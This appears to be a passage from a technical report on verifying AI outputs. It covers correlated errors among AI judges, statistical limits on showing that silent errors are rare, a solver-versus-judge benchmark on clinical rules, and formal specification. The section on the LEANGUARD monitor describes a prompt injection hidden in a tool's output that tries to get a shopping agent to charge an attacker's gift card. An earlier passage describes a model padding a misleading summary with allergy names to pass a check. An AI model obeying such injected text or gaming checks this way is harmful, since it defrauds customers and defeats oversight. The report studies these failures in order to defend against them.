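For nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges cannot raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. People also disagreed about some of the items, so "wrong" sometimes only means "unlike the majority". However, Kohli calculated that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall.

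If two checkers in a pipeline each have a miss rate m and their misses have correlation r, both miss an error with probability m² + r × m × (1 − m). With m at 5% and the same correlation of 0.391, both miss 2.1% of errors, over eight times the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent.

Choosing judges from different developers helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families, which made its 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Asking the same judges again can increase the share of wrong answers they accept. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), a judge picked at random from a pool of eight accepted 50.7%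 of wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a majority of nine such calls accepted 53.4%. On a set of science questions, though, repeated calls reduced the share accepted.

It matters even more whether the judge shares errors with the system it judges. *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that models answering questions about medical images were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even in a fresh session that hid where the answer came from. A different model can also miss the error, because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language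 Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

However, AI judges sometimes make mostly different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether agents' work met a list of requirements, and their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. The panel in *SynthAVE* also did better than any of its members. A second judge can be worth having, but a team has to measure how often the judges miss the same error and can't calculate it by multiplying their separate miss rates.

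The voting rule also affects how many errors a panel of AI judges catches. A majority vote of the 14 judges that Jain and colleagues tested caught only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised this to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The veto is better for reducing silent errors, but it still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback.

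### What human reviewers miss

PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, and 13 to 15 of the 20 did not adequately correct the errors, which suggests a miss rate of roughly 65% to 75%. Three-quarters of the physicians nevertheless considered the drafts safe.

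Reviewers catch fewer of an AI's errors when it cites support for them. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians whose accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. The physicians resisted the model's wrong advice 92% of the time when it came without a supporting citation, but only 35% of the time when it came with one. Adding citations to make review easier could therefore increase a pipeline's silent errors, unless reviewers check whether the source settles the question.

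Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

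Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But garbled dictation may be easier to spot than a fluent false statement. *For the record* adds that omissions are hard for people to notice too, so a human reviewer and an AI judge may well miss the same ones.

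### The rule of three

All these miss rates are large enough to measure with a few hundred examples, but it is much harder to show that silent errors are very rare.

Suppose a team examines n randomly chosen outputs and finds no silent errors. The true rate p could still be above zero. The chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

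(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean sample of 300 outputs shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%.

A limit on a checker's miss rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, should be calculated from the number of wrong answers tested, but it is easy to use the total instead. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a symbolic checker for mathematics answers. In a comparison on 400 answers, an AI judge never rejected one that the checker had accepted, and the paper concludes that the checker's false-positive rate is at most 3/400, or 0.75%. Because the 400 include both right and wrong answers, 0.75% limits the share of all answers that the checker wrongly accepts. The limit on its miss rate would be higher, because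 there were fewer than 400 wrong answers. The calculation also assumes that the AI judge would have rejected any wrong answer that the checker accepted.

To show that fewer than one output in a million is a silent error, a team must review three million outputs and find no silent errors. A pipeline that produces a million outputs a year takes three years to produce that many. If an expert needs five minutes to judge each output, the review takes 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work. If the expert finds one silent error, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of outputs reviewed, and the team needs 4.7 million outputs.

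The team could measure the miss rate separately, which takes fewer test cases. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a miss rate of one in 10,000 would meet the target, and demonstrating it takes 30,000 wrong outputs with no misses. The team could create these by planting errors, but the result applies to real errors only if the planted ones resemble them, and a model's own mistakes are probably harder to spot. The cases must also be independent, because 30,000 examples of the same faulty rule are closer to one trial than to 30,000.

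The rule requires much less checking for modest targets. Showing that fewer than one output in 1,000 is a silent error requires checking 3,000 outputs, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. Many teams could manage that.

### Why testing cannot demonstrate extreme reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a requirement that a flight system have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in 10 billion hours, so testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years, on average, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take about 114 years.

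Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from a different direction. They ask what someone with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 without one is therefore only 50%. A 50% chance of running a billion hours without a failure requires a billion failure-free hours of testing. An engineer can claim more only by starting with a strong belief that the system is reliable, in which case very little of the confidence comes from the test.

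Fixing faults as they turn up makes failures rarer, but with diminishing returns. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The most frequent faults appear early, and those that remain take longer to find and improve reliability less when removed. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the team has to start the test again. The same applies whenever someone changes the model or the prompt in an AI pipeline.

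Another idea was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli calculate that if three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two of them fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even versions written separately fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. Kohli measured this problem in AI judges.

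Testing can't justify the independence assumption either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, joint failures are 1,000 times more common than they would be if failures were independent, yet 100 years of testing would most likely not produce one.

They do allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. Many AI pipelines seem to fit this, because a computer can run test cases far faster than real ones arrive. But something must also decide whether each answer is right. A team with a fast, reliable way to do that could use it as the checker, but for a medical note or a contract there usually isn't one.

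Reliability statistics can still be useful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research for the British defence ministry, argues that such methods don't suit every piece of software but give valuable support where they do. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that demonstrating extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

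Littlewood and Strigini did not think that proof solved the problem either. They warned that proofs can contain mistakes and that a proof applies to a formal description of a system, which may not match the real one. In 1993, they knew of no practical problem for which proofs gave nearly complete assurance. Later proofs about the seL4 kernel make that remark look dated, but a formal description may still not match the real system.

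### Comparing the checkers directly

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) directly compares a solver, AI judges, random testing and physicians. Its benchmark, CIV-Bench, contains 832 sets of clinical rules, each with a safety property. The rules violate the property in 612 cases and satisfy it in 220. Some properties concern a single visit, such as never recommending two drugs that are dangerous together. Others span several visits, such as keeping a patient's unmet social need on record until someone resolves it. The benchmark covers eight areas of care and has an extra tier of deliberately hard problems, such as one dangerous exception among many irrelevant rules.

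The researchers worked out the correct answers without a solver by going through every possible input or every state the rules could reach. They then gave the same rule sets to each automated checker.

| Checker | Violations found, of 612 | False alarms, of 220 | Average time per rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver (Z3) | 612 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
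| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |

The solver and GPT-5.5, the strongest model available to the researchers, made no errors. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave 17 wrong verdicts, all on the hard tier: 11 false alarms and six violations that it declared safe. It failed to flag ten violations in total, and the paper doesn't explain the other four. It found all 528 violations outside the hard tier.

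Random testing missed 43 violations. It found every violation that required four or fewer conditions to hold at once, but only 56.5% of those that required six and 35.7% of those that required twelve. Such a decline is expected, because a random input has a 1 in 4,096 chance of meeting twelve yes-or-no conditions, so 1,000 tests find the violation only about 22% of the time. Of the 43 missed violations, 27 were in realistic rule sets where the violation occurred only after a particular sequence of visits.

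Three physicians also reviewed 30 of the rule sets, 20 of which contained a violation. By majority vote they found 16 of the 20 and raised one false alarm, though they often disagreed with each other. They found every violation that involved up to three conditions but only one of the four that involved six. The solver and the AI judge each found all 20 violations, and random testing found 18. Three physicians are too few to generalize from, and physicians don't usually trace interactions between written rules.

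The researchers also encoded parts of three published guidelines. For each, they gave the solver a faithful version and a version with a plausible copying error.

- For feverish infants aged 8 to 60 days, the American Academy of Pediatrics' guideline keeps those with a high-risk blood marker in hospital. The solver proved this for all 1,696 combinations of age and markers. When the researchers left out one marker, the neutrophil count, it returned a 22-day-old with a high count whom the rules would send home.
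- The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists calls for urgent treatment in pregnancy if sustained blood pressure reaches 160 systolic or 110 diastolic. When the researchers changed "or" to "and", the solver returned a patient with only one dangerous reading, who would go untreated.
- The American stroke guideline rules out the clot-dissolving drug alteplase at a blood pressure of 185/110 or above, or if there is bleeding in the brain. When the researchers dropped the diastolic limit, the solver returned a patient who would get the drug despite a diastolic pressure that forbids it.

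All three faithful versions passed. Because the researchers planted the errors, this exercise shows that a solver can catch such errors, but not how often people make them.

The benchmark has other limits. Its rule sets are synthetic, and their variables are yes-or-no values, ordered categories and whole numbers within a range, while real rules often involve exact doses and times. A physician among the researchers wrote the safety properties, and the study did not use a live clinical system. The AI judges read neatly laid-out rules, which is easier than reviewing a conversation. The researchers work for Waymark, which provides care services to Medicaid patients.

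### When the kind of evidence matters

The researchers had predicted that the solver would find more violations than the AI judges, but it did not find more than GPT-5.5. They concluded that a solver's advantage is the kind of evidence it returns, not its detection rate.

The evidence for "violated" verdicts hardly differs between the solver and GPT-5.5. Both gave a concrete example of every violation, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the rules on the example. A team that only wants to find faults in its rules could use either.

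A "safe" verdict from the solver is a proof that covers every input to that rule set, while the same verdict from GPT-5.5 is a judgment supported by its test record. GPT-5.5 missed none of the 612 violations, but by the rule of three, its miss rate could still be as high as about 0.5% at 95% confidence. For the hard tier alone, with 84 violations, the bound is about 3.6%. The true rates may be far lower, but these results can't show that.

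The solver's evidence depends more on testing than the paper's conclusion suggests, because the program that translates the rules into formulas has not itself been proved correct. The researchers tested it by comparing its verdicts with the known answers. During the study they also found that their verifier had briefly reported a solver timeout as "holds", which counted an unanswered question as a proof of safety. They corrected it to report an abstention. An engineer can at least inspect the program and repair a fault like this, whereas nobody can inspect GPT-5.5 to see which rule set it will misjudge next.

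A simple loop that tries all 1,696 combinations gives the same guarantee as the solver, and the researchers produced their own answer key by trying every input. The solver becomes necessary when there are too many combinations to try.

Whether the stronger evidence is worth paying for depends mostly on the cost of a missed violation. Suppose 10% of new rule sets contain a violation and the judge misses 0.5% of them, the highest rate consistent with its record. One rule set in 2,000 would then go into use with an undetected violation. If that costs $100,000, the expected loss is $50 per rule set, and a proof adds little. If the rules govern so many patients or payments that the loss would be $100 million, the expected loss is $50,000 per rule set, and the team would need to examine many more violations to rule that figure out. The solver's speed hardly matters here, since GPT-5.5 would need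 less than an hour and a half for all 832 rule sets.

A low failure rate on typical cases gives little assurance against an attacker, who searches for the one input that breaks the rules instead of choosing inputs at random. A proof covers every input, including the attacker's.

A judge's measured miss rate also applies only to the model that was tested. Eminovic and colleagues note that GPT-6.1-Sol had no dated version, so its provider could update the model behind that name at any time. After an update, a team would have to measure the miss rate again, while a proof about an unchanged rule set would still hold.

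## Which properties can be stated precisely enough for a solver or type system?

The solver could prove things about the clinical rule sets because the researchers had written every safety property as a formula over a few well-defined variables. Many of the properties people most want from an AI system, such as a correct diagnosis or a fair summary, have no known formula. A property is encodable to the degree that people can state it in a formal language, using data the checker can observe, in a form a machine can decide. A single output can have some properties that are easy to encode and others that are impossible to encode, so a team has to assess each property separately.

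### Five tests

Before buying or building anything, a team can check whether a property can be encoded. Suppose a hospital wants no patient to receive an overdose of a particular drug.

Every term in the property needs a precise definition. A solver can't check for an "overdose" until someone defines it as a comparison, such as more than 15 mg per kilogram of body weight. Someone then has to decide whether the limit applies to each dose or each day, and whether to use a very obese patient's actual weight. If a term still needs interpretation after a few rounds of this, it probably isn't ready to be written as a formula.

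The checker may not be able to observe every quantity in the formula. It has the weight in the patient's record, which may be a year old, and it may have no access to a dose that another hospital gave that morning. In both cases the formula can hold while the patient gets too much of the drug.

A property is easier to state precisely when the people responsible for it agree on borderline cases. One simple way to check is to have two clinicians label the same 100 borderline cases separately. If they disagree on 20, any yes-or-no formula will contradict one of them on each of those 20, so it will contradict them on an average of at least 10 cases each. Better logic can't resolve these disagreements, so the clinicians have to settle the disputed cases or leave them out of the formula.

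A machine must be able to decide the question at the size the team needs. A dose ceiling is easy to check because it only requires multiplying by a constant. Other questions take too long to decide or have no general method of solution.

A well-stated property should still apply when the system around it changes. The hospital will replace its software and its language model far more often than its dose limit, so a property that mentions only the limit will outlast those changes, but one that refers to column 14 of an export file will have to be rewritten. The programming newsletter Computer Things applies the same idea to tests: if developers have to change a test when they have only reorganised a program's internals, the test doesn't correspond to a requirement.

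In Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, Mike Dodds, who plans verification projects for the company's clients, gives a similar list. In his experience, the most useful specifications are mathematically clean, easy to reason about, encapsulated (with a clear boundary between the system and everything else), broadly agreed upon and stable under change. "Easy to reason about" is a stricter test than whether a machine can decide the question, because people should also be able to understand the system by reading its specification. A solver may handle a 50-line formula in milliseconds, but the formula is little help if the clinician who has to approve it can't follow it.

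### Why most systems have no complete specification

Dodds distinguishes difficult projects from merely expensive ones. He imagines aliens who will spare humanity if it formally verifies GCC, a widely used compiler, within a year. This would cost an absurd amount, but people know how to do it because they have already built a verified compiler. If the aliens demanded a verified web browser instead, nobody could say what to prove. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels have the five marks and are also the well-known successes of formal verification. Dodds considers them a tiny, unrepresentative niche.

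His evidence is mostly experience with clients. A client who is asked for a specification produces two slides or 7,000 pages of requirements. When the verifiers find that the system contradicts the document, the client replies that it doesn't matter, or that the team changed that part six months ago. When they ask whether the specification should allow some unusual behaviour, the client has never thought about it. Usually nobody has a complete and consistent view of the system, because engineers don't need one to build a system that works.

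PDF is hard to specify precisely, even though it has a well-maintained standard and many working implementations. Users tend to blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so readers try to repair files that break the standard, and each does it slightly differently. In a large collection of PDFs, some files clearly follow the standard and some are clearly malicious, but for most of them Dodds and his colleagues could not say whether they were good or bad. Galois worked on a formal PDF specification for several years, but by Dodds's account it neither describes what real readers do nor settles what they should do.

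This is a strong argument against expecting a complete specification for most software. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* adds that writing one for a messy real-world application is often harder than writing the application. This is less of a problem for a team checking AI output, because it can choose one property and leave the rest unspecified. Dodds himself gives the example of Rust, whose compiler guarantees that a program written in its safe subset makes no memory errors, whatever else the program does. Similarly, a developer wouldn't need to define what counts as a PDF to prove that no file makes a PDF reader write outside its own memory.

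A team will probably still have some of the same conversations about a single property. These can be useful even if no proof follows because, as Dodds notes, writing a specification tends to uncover most of a system's bugs.

### What each kind of tool can express

Type systems work well for enforcing properties of a program's structure. Besides keeping units apart, a type can require every referral to contain a patient identifier and a side of the body. It can also restrict how a record changes state. Suppose a pharmacy program has one type for draft prescriptions and another for approved ones. If the dispensing function accepts only approved prescriptions, and only the pharmacist's sign-off can create one, then no code, including code an AI system adds later, can dispense a draft without bypassing the types.

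Some languages have types that can express more properties. Imperial College London describes refinement types, which attach a condition to an ordinary type, such as requiring a whole number to be greater than zero. Dependent types can refer to values, so the type of a matrix multiplication can require the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows. A compiler can't know what an AI model will output, so the program needs a check that either turns the raw output into a typed value or rejects it when it arrives. The types then prevent later code from bypassing the check.

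SMT solvers suit rules with numbers and conditions. They handle linear arithmetic (sums, comparisons and multiplication by fixed numbers), which is enough for many dose limits, tax bands and account balances. They can also use bit vectors to represent fixed-length machine numbers, including overflow behavior. They work well for finite rules too, such as eligibility conditions built from yes-or-no facts and categories.

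Properties about the order of events need temporal logic, which adds terms such as "before", "since" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. An airline might require its AI agent to look up a reservation before cancelling it, which a monitor can check from the record of past events. But a monitor can never report a violation of "every complaint eventually gets an answer", because the answer might still come later. If the team changes "eventually" to "within five working days", which is probably closer to what it wanted, the monitor can report a violation once the deadline passes.

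Proof assistants can also handle properties of data of unlimited size. For example, "decompressing a compressed file returns the original" applies to files of every length, so its proof usually needs induction, which means showing that the property holds for the smallest case and that if it holds for one case, it holds for the next. No general procedure is guaranteed to find such proofs.

### What a machine can decide

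A class of questions is decidable if some procedure answers every question in it correctly in finite time. Linear arithmetic is decidable for whole numbers and real numbers. Bit vectors are decidable because they have only finitely many values. Questions that multiply two unknowns are still decidable for real numbers, but the time required can grow extremely fast. Mathematicians proved in 1970 that no general procedure can exist for such questions about whole numbers.

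A billing rule that multiplies an unknown number of items by an unknown price in cents falls outside the decidable class. But the team can add limits, such as at most 10,000 items at no more than $1 million each, which leave a finite number of cases. The proof then applies only within those limits, so the software has to reject anything outside them.

This matters mainly for proofs that cover all inputs, because both numbers on a single bill are already known.

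A solver can still take too long to answer a decidable question. A rule set with 300 yes-or-no facts has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, far too many to check one by one. Solvers instead rule out large groups of combinations at once, which often works well on rules that people wrote. But no known method is fast for every formula.

Computer scientists study the worst case through a problem called 3-SAT. It asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which involves at most three of the variables. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that any method for 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n in the worst case. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, reported that month. According to Aaronson (2026), an OpenAI model found an algorithm whose running time grows roughly like

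exp(n / √log n)

This running time grows more slowly than any true exponential but faster than any polynomial, such as n³. Taken literally, with natural logarithms, the formula gives about 10¹⁶⁵ steps for 1,000 variables, so the discovery doesn't make the worst cases practical. Whether a polynomial method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open. An argument that a certain check must take exponential time can no longer rest on the hypothesis and needs another stated basis.

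A team can estimate how long its own rules will take by running the solver on rule sets of the expected size and recording how often it times out or returns "unknown". This is better than relying on a worst-case result, which doesn't predict the time for a particular set of rules.

### Four classes of property

A property that passes all five tests can be fully encoded. Examples are "no dose exceeds 15 mg/kg" and "the ledger balances", which can be encoded because it only requires total debits to equal total credits. Both are narrower than what people ultimately want. A dose below the ceiling can be too low to work, and a ledger still balances if someone books a payment to the wrong customer.

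For other properties, a team can encode only a necessary condition, meaning something that must hold if the property does. Nobody has a formula for "the summary omits nothing important". But if a hospital decides that allergies are always important, it can require every allergy on record to appear in the summary. A summary that fails this check has certainly omitted something important, while one that passes may have left out a stroke. (Someone or something also has to work out which allergies the text mentions, which can itself go wrong.)

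A proxy is a measurable stand-in that usually agrees with the property but doesn't have to. Whether a diagnosis is right depends on a fact about the patient's body that the checker usually can't observe, so a team could instead check whether the recorded findings meet the published criteria for the disease. Some patients meet the criteria without having the disease, and others have it without meeting them, so even a perfectly sound check would accept some wrong diagnoses and reject some right ones.

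*A new way to think about specifications* (Jackson, 2018) describes a proxy that failed. An Airbus A320 uses reverse thrust to slow down after landing and has to disable it in the air. In Jackson's simplified account, the software treated the plane as airborne when it received no pulses from turning wheels. At Warsaw in 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway and its wheels slid instead of turning properly. The software followed its specification and kept reverse thrust disabled, even though the plane was on the ground.

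Proxies can also get worse once an AI system optimises for them, a problem that *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) discusses as Goodhart's law. This is a risk in pipelines that return each failure to the model and let it try again. If the check looks for the names of all recorded allergies, the model can pass by adding a list of names to the end of a misleading summary.

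The remaining properties, such as "reasonable care", can't be encoded, because any formula would either leave the difficult word undefined or replace it with something people don't accept as equivalent.

| Property | Class | What a formal check can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dose exceeds 15 mg/kg | Fully encodable | The dose is within the limit for the recorded weight | Whether the drug and dose suit the patient |
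| The ledger balances | Fully encodable | Debits equal credits | Whether each entry is genuine and in the right account |
| The summary omits nothing important | Necessary condition | Every recorded allergy appears | Whether anything else important is missing |
| The diagnosis is right | Proxy | The recorded findings meet the criteria | Whether the patient has the disease |
| The company took reasonable care | Not encodable | At most, that staff completed certain steps | Whether those steps were enough |

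A team can apply this sorting to its own past errors. Suppose it has found 100 silent errors, and 35 of them broke a ceiling, a necessary condition or a proxy that it could have encoded. It can then estimate its encodable share, the fraction of present silent errors that would violate some encodable property, at about 35%. The true share could be quite different, because the silent errors people find may not resemble the ones they never find.

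### Vague legal and clinical terms

Laws, contracts and clinical guidelines are full of vague words such as "reasonable", "promptly", "stable" and "severe". Dalrymple and colleagues point out that "harm" is also vague, since in borderline cases people dispute whether someone was harmed. More data may not settle such a dispute, because the disagreement can be about how to use the word.

In law this vagueness is often deliberate. It lets a court judge whether someone took reasonable care in the circumstances, including circumstances that nobody foresaw when the law was made. A company can encode specific duties, such as returning every urgent call within an hour, but a court may still find that it was careless despite meeting all of them. If the company's compliance software reports "reasonable care: proved", it has proved only that the company met the encoded duties.

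One way to encode a vague term like "promptly" is to set a fixed cut-off, such as 60 minutes. This works well when the people responsible have the authority to adopt the cut-off as the rule. Otherwise it is a proxy, and the checker will accept a delay of 59 minutes and reject one of 61, though the two are hardly different.

A more cautious solution is to encode only the clear cases. Suppose a hospital may transfer only "stable" patients. Its doctors might agree that anyone with normal readings for 12 hours is stable and that anyone who needed emergency treatment in the past hour is not. The checker decides those cases and sends everyone in between to a doctor. If 700 of 1,000 patients are clearly stable and 100 clearly are not, the doctors have 200 left to assess. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar approach for AI safety, using conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary.

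The checker can also require a record that a named doctor judged the patient stable. "Dr Lee signed the transfer form after the last blood test" is easy to encode. It proves that an authorized doctor made the decision at the right time, but not that the decision was correct.

### Why actions are easier to encode than prose

To refund an order, an AI agent has to call a tool with an order number, an amount and a payment method. These are named fields with definite values, and the company's database already records who owns the order. An email telling the customer about the refund could express the same commitment in thousands of ways, or only imply it.

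In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built a runtime monitor around this difference, with its policies written in Lean. In one example, text hidden in a tool's output instructs a shopping agent to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The monitor denies the call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't confirmed the charge. It takes both facts from trusted records, so the agent can't satisfy the policy by claiming that the customer agreed.

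Some of the rules concern the current state, such as whether the order belongs to the logged-in customer. Others concern the past, with temporal operators for what held at the previous relevant event, what happened at least once, and what has held continuously since some event. The monitor allows a call only if at least one rule permits it, every applicable requirement holds, no rule forbids it and no check ended in an error, so a missing order status leads to a denial. The researchers proved in Lean that the program's decisions always match the policy's formal meaning.

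The researchers' policies for simulated retail, airline and telecom customer service took 45 rules and 583 lines of Lean for 43 tools. An AI system drafted the rules and people corrected them. They encoded only the part of each company policy that a monitor can enforce on tool calls, so the line count isn't evidence that a whole policy would be as short.

The tests covered five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks each. Without the monitor, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the rules and changed something. With it, they made none, as the design guarantees. The agents completed 72.7% of tasks without the monitor and 70.9% with it when it explained its denials, a difference that could be due to chance. In retail, however, the completion rate fell by 7.9 percentage points. An AI judge still rated 6.5% of the monitored runs as violating the written policy. Some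 of these were the judge's mistakes, since it couldn't see the trusted records, but others involved requirements missing from the Lean policy, such as not transferring a customer to a human too early.

A second benchmark, which tested the monitor against attackers, shows the difference between actions and prose most clearly. The success rate of attacks made directly through the user's instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%. Much of this drop came from giving agents almost no permission to change anything, which also cut their success on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. But in telecom, where legitimate tasks rarely needed such permission, the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4% and legitimate success stayed at about 75%.

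The monitor did much less against attacks where the harm was in the agent's reply. In customer service and travel, these succeeded 41.0% of the time without it and 30.2% with it. Across the benchmark, 289 attacks succeeded even though the monitor allowed no calls that changed anything. The harm came from text, such as a misreported bill, a false statement of company policy or a manipulated diagnosis.

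Some actions are also hard to encode. The monitor blocked 5,792 calls because it couldn't determine what they would do, and almost half of those were general shell commands, which can do nearly anything on a computer. An agent with 20 narrow tools is much easier to check than one with a command line, so a team that designs the tools can make its pipeline easier to encode.

Consent can also be only partly encoded. The monitor can prove that a confirmation exists for exactly this refund and that the agent hasn't used it before, but not that the customer meant to agree. In the experiments a language model simulated the customer's confirmation screen, and some of the confirmations it produced were wrong.

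When a team can't encode a property, it can sometimes check a later step instead. Dalrymple and colleagues note that engineers can formalise safety for a self-driving car as a whole even when they can't formalise what it means for its camera software to recognise objects correctly. Similarly, a hospital that can't define a good summary can require its pharmacy system never to dispense a drug on the patient's allergy list, whatever the summary contains.

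### The dispute over the physical world

AI safety researchers dispute how far this approach extends. Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe" AI, which combines a mathematical model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification within the model. The guarantee can also be an upper limit on the probability of harm. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only path to safely controlled artificial general intelligence. They want secure hardware, such as DNA synthesis machines and drones, that operates only after checking a proof of safety.

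Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification only to rule out certain faults in the software that landed NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect code would still leave about 80% of that risk.

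Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that proving a new virus harmless to people would require simulating years of a human body's life. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one unusually simple cell's life. A full simulation would also need measurements of the body that nobody can yet make. Even with a valid proof about a DNA machine, a buyer would still have to confirm that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

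In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) makes a related objection, although he likes formal methods and maintains a popular software-testing library. He thinks a world model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why. He estimates that proving that DNA is safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

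Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection about world models. Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, they argue, and a formal model at least states them where others can challenge them. The model can also include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

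A guarantee over 1,000 steps holds with a probability of at least 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but the bound drops to 37% if ε is one in a thousand. This is a fair answer in principle, but someone still has to establish ε. If they do it by testing alone, the proof depends on the same kind of evidence it was supposed to improve on. By the rule of three, showing that ε is below one in a million takes about three million independent steps without an error.

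A reader replying to Dickson makes a better case for the proposals by narrowing them. The reader points out that Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, a guarantee that doesn't require simulating a human body. A machine can check whether a DNA sequence matches anything on a list of prohibited ones, because this only requires comparing strings of letters. Passing the check is necessary for a sequence to be harmless but not sufficient, since the list may omit dangerous sequences. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise recommend starting with well-specified problems, such as proving that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials.

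The critics seem right that broad properties such as "harmless to humans" can't be stated precisely enough, at least for now. Most of their objections don't rule out the narrower proposals, though the machine still has to match its description. For an AI system that controls a drug pump, a team could prove a limit on the rate that the software commands. Proving what concentration the drug will reach in the patient's blood would require a model of the patient, and the guarantee would be only as good as that model.

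More capable AI doesn't resolve the dispute by itself. Dickson expected AI to help more with finding proofs than with modelling the world, and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how strong AI has become at mathematics. Dodds predicts that once proofs are easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because no AI can tell them what they want. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful, expecting AI to suggest specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates differ. That would help people notice what they hadn't decided, although they would still have to decide it.

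The British government's research agency ARIA funds a programme based on the guaranteed-safe approach. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from training AI models to building verification tools and focuses first on cybersecurity. Ammann's stated reasons are that AI advanced faster than expected and that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely, so the change is not a concession to the critics. The programme still aims to cover physical systems such as power grids, but software is a sensible place to start because much of what a proof has to describe is already code. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions behind them. Part of the programme is developing better ways for people to write and audit these.

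## How often is a requirement or an answer mistranslated into logic?

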